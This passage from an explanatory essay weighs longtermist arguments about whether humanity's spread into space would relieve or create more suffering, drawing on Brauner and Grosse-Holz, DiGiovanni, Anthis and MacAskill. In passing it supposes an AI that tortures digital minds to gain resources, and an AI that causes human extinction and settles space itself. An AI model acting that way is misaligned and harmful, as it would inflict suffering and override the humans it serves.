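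They then make a second estimate for people who care only about reducing suffering. It asks whether a surviving humanity would relieve more suffering than it creates. Settlers might discover that space already contains beings who suffer, and might help them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make four assumptions, which they call wild guesses:

- There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things that we would care about if we understood more.
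- If it does, altruists will spend 25 per cent of their resources on relieving the suffering they find.
- Altruists will spend 40 times as much on their aims as people with exactly opposite values spend on theirs.
- The same resources can relieve as much suffering as they can create.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz count only the resources that agents spend for or against what we would value on reflection. About 2.5 per cent of these resources create suffering. Altruists have nearly all the rest, so about 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 per cent relieve it. On these numbers, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it created. They consider this an upper bound, because altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

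The third assumption has the least support. In a 2021 reply, DiGiovanni accepts the other assumptions for the sake of argument but allows a ratio of at most 10 to 1. DiGiovanni argues that values that spread through space will probably favour creating more life, and that people who hold them may increase extreme suffering while trying to do good. For example, they might help a struggling alien species by making it far more numerous.

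If r is the ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's method makes the two sides equal when

1/r = 0.05 × (1 − 1/r), which gives r = 21.

(Their method treats 1/r as the anti-altruistic share. The exact share is 1/(r + 1), which would put the break-even point at 20.)

| Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Share creating suffering | Share relieving suffering | Balance |
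|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% | +2.4% |
| 21 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 10 to 1 | 10% | 4.5% | −5.5% |

The two guesses fall on either side of the break-even point, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between them. The surveys of cruel attitudes described earlier don't help much, because they measure how many people have such wishes, not how much they would spend on them.

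This estimate leaves out threats. The ratio compares agents who want good things with agents who want bad things for their own sake. An AI that wants paperclips and tortures digital minds to get them belongs to neither group, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be compatible with any number of threats. At 40 to 1, the surplus of relief over harm is only 2.4 per cent of the resources that the estimate covers. If altruists had about 20 per cent of all resources, threats carried out with about half of 1 per cent of the total could cancel that surplus.

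The assumption of equal efficiency is also optimistic, because someone who creates suffering on purpose can design minds for it, while someone who relieves it has to find existing minds and work out how to help them. If the same resources could create twice as much suffering as they could relieve, the balance would turn slightly negative even at 40 to 1.

Anthis lists 23 arguments about whether expansion into space would be good in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*. Six favour expansion, including moral progress and the benefits of cooperation. Six count against it, including humanity's record of harming animals, the tendency of evolution to produce suffering, and threats. The other 11 could favour either side, including the relative weight of suffering and happiness, the nature of digital minds, and what would happen in space without us.

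Anthis gave each argument a positive or negative score and combined the scores in several ways, using both personal estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the different estimates and methods gave each result, not how likely each kind of future is.

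How one combines the scores can change the answer. Suppose two arguments score +3 each and another scores −4. Adding them gives +2. But if each extra point makes an argument ten times as strong, the sum is 1,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = −8,000. Anthis recommends trying both kinds of scale and taking all such estimates "with golf balls of salt".

A list like this makes people consider arguments they might otherwise ignore. Anthis reports raising the subject with many longtermists and guesses that more than 90 per cent of them had never considered whether expansion might be bad. But a single score represents threats poorly, because their importance depends on other items in the list. A threat to torture digital minds is much less serious if they can't feel, and far more serious if producing suffering takes very few resources. Anthis notes some of these connections and warns against counting the same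 evidence twice, but adding up scores can't fully account for how the items interact.

### What this means for preventing extinction

Preventing human extinction looks enormously valuable if the future will probably be good, but its value is less clear if the future will probably be bad. Even then, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome extinction.

MacAskill argues that even optimists should pay more attention to the quality of the future. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, its future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all risk of extinction and similar catastrophes would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent = 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Nobody could do either completely, and improving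 the quality of the future may be much harder, so MacAskill considers the two kinds of work roughly comparable in priority.

He also points out that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated. This makes the threat argument more relevant to people who work to prevent extinction, because the futures they save may be the ones in which powerful groups are worst at settling disputes.

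#### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Preventing extinction would let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space, a benefit called option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit adds little, because the concern is descendants who would choose badly.

They illustrate this with four equally likely cases and invented values. In each case, either good or indifferent agents control the future, and either a suffering-focused view or a more balanced one is right.

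| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good agents could decide not to settle space, the −10 would become 0 and the average would rise to −1.25. This option value helps, but the average is still negative because the −100 is unchanged. In a separate model, where the value of the future very probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, option value is worth only 0.07.

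Anthis also objects that an argument assuming future people will choose well begs the question, because pessimists fear they will choose badly. A second objection is that a civilisation that has spread out may be unable to stop, especially if it has sent out probes that copy themselves. Every group would have to agree to hold back, since one willing group is enough to settle space. The rivalries that lead to threats would make such an agreement hard to reach and even harder to enforce.

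#### Who would settle space instead

Human extinction might not leave the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived us. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space at around 50 per cent. If we treat both chances as 50 per cent and assume that a new species on Earth would also settle space, there is a 25 per cent chance that our region stays empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing our extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears.

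For pessimists, the same possibility is a reason to prefer human survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that other civilisations would probably share fewer of our values, so a future that we settled might be the lesser evil. DiGiovanni states the condition for this. If human settlement would be bad, others have a probability p of settling space after our extinction, and their settlement would be x times as bad as ours, then human survival is better only if

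px > 1, or equivalently x > 1/p.

If p is 75 per cent, the others would have to be more than a third worse than us. But a new species on Earth might take millions of years to evolve, and by then less of the universe would be within reach. If latecomers could settle only half as much space, each region they settled would have to be more than 2.7 times as bad as it would be under humans.

There is little evidence about whether alien civilisations would be more or less compassionate than ours. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and to some animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. A civilisation with very different values might do less of what we consider good and also less of what we consider bad. This is more likely because threats to cause suffering work only where somebody powerful cares about that suffering. A universe full of indifferent aliens might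 contain a great deal of accidental suffering but hardly any torture meant to influence altruists.

Human extinction caused by an AI would be a special case, because the AI would probably settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would favour a future shaped by humans over one shaped by such an AI. DiGiovanni, looking only at suffering, tentatively thinks the AI might cause slightly less of it than humans would. MacAskill expects most readers to judge the AI's civilisation worse, but notes that this is a judgement about the quality of a civilisation, like a preference for one country over another as the leading world power. Anyone who makes that judgement confidently can't also say that the quality of the distant future is impossible to predict.

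#### Effects on cooperation

Work to prevent extinction also helps prevent disasters that some people would survive. A nuclear war or engineered pandemic is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might be poorer, less trusting and quicker to race one another towards dangerous technology, which could make later conflicts worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such disasters has about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. They add that much of the work to prevent extinction promotes peace and cooperation between countries.

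DiGiovanni accepts that these benefits are real, but argues that anyone who mainly wants more cooperation should promote it directly. Some disasters could also make it less likely that humanity ever develops the technology to cause suffering on a cosmic scale. DiGiovanni still thinks preventing the disasters most likely to damage global cooperation is promising, even for people who care mostly about suffering.

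#### Why pessimists do not try to cause extinction

Writers on both sides reject destroying humanity, though some of these arguments might seem to support it. DiGiovanni argues that violence would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, that altruists should cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs, and that an attempt to cause extinction might instead leave survivors in a brutal, divided world. Ordinary moral sense and uncertainty about ethics also weigh heavily against destroying humanity.

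Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote other suffering-focused writers who reach similar conclusions. The philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals, and sees no ethical value in contemplating the destruction of civilisation. Tomasik no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI, but recommends that people who want to prevent suffering choose more clearly beneficial projects. MacAskill, who often reasons very abstractly himself, says he would not abandon common sense for arguments of this kind, especially if they recommended something that seemed wrong or harmful.

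The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want preventing extinction to remain a central part of longtermist work. Anthis would move some of those resources towards improving the quality of the future, and DiGiovanni would put reducing s-risks ahead of preventing extinction. MacAskill currently suspects that making good futures better should usually come before work on s-risks, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. His other reason is that s-risks are so hard to reduce that many people who worked on them now describe themselves as "clueless" about what would help. He is far from certain about this ranking, and says s-risks might be the top priority for some people, depending on their values and how much they think they can achieve.
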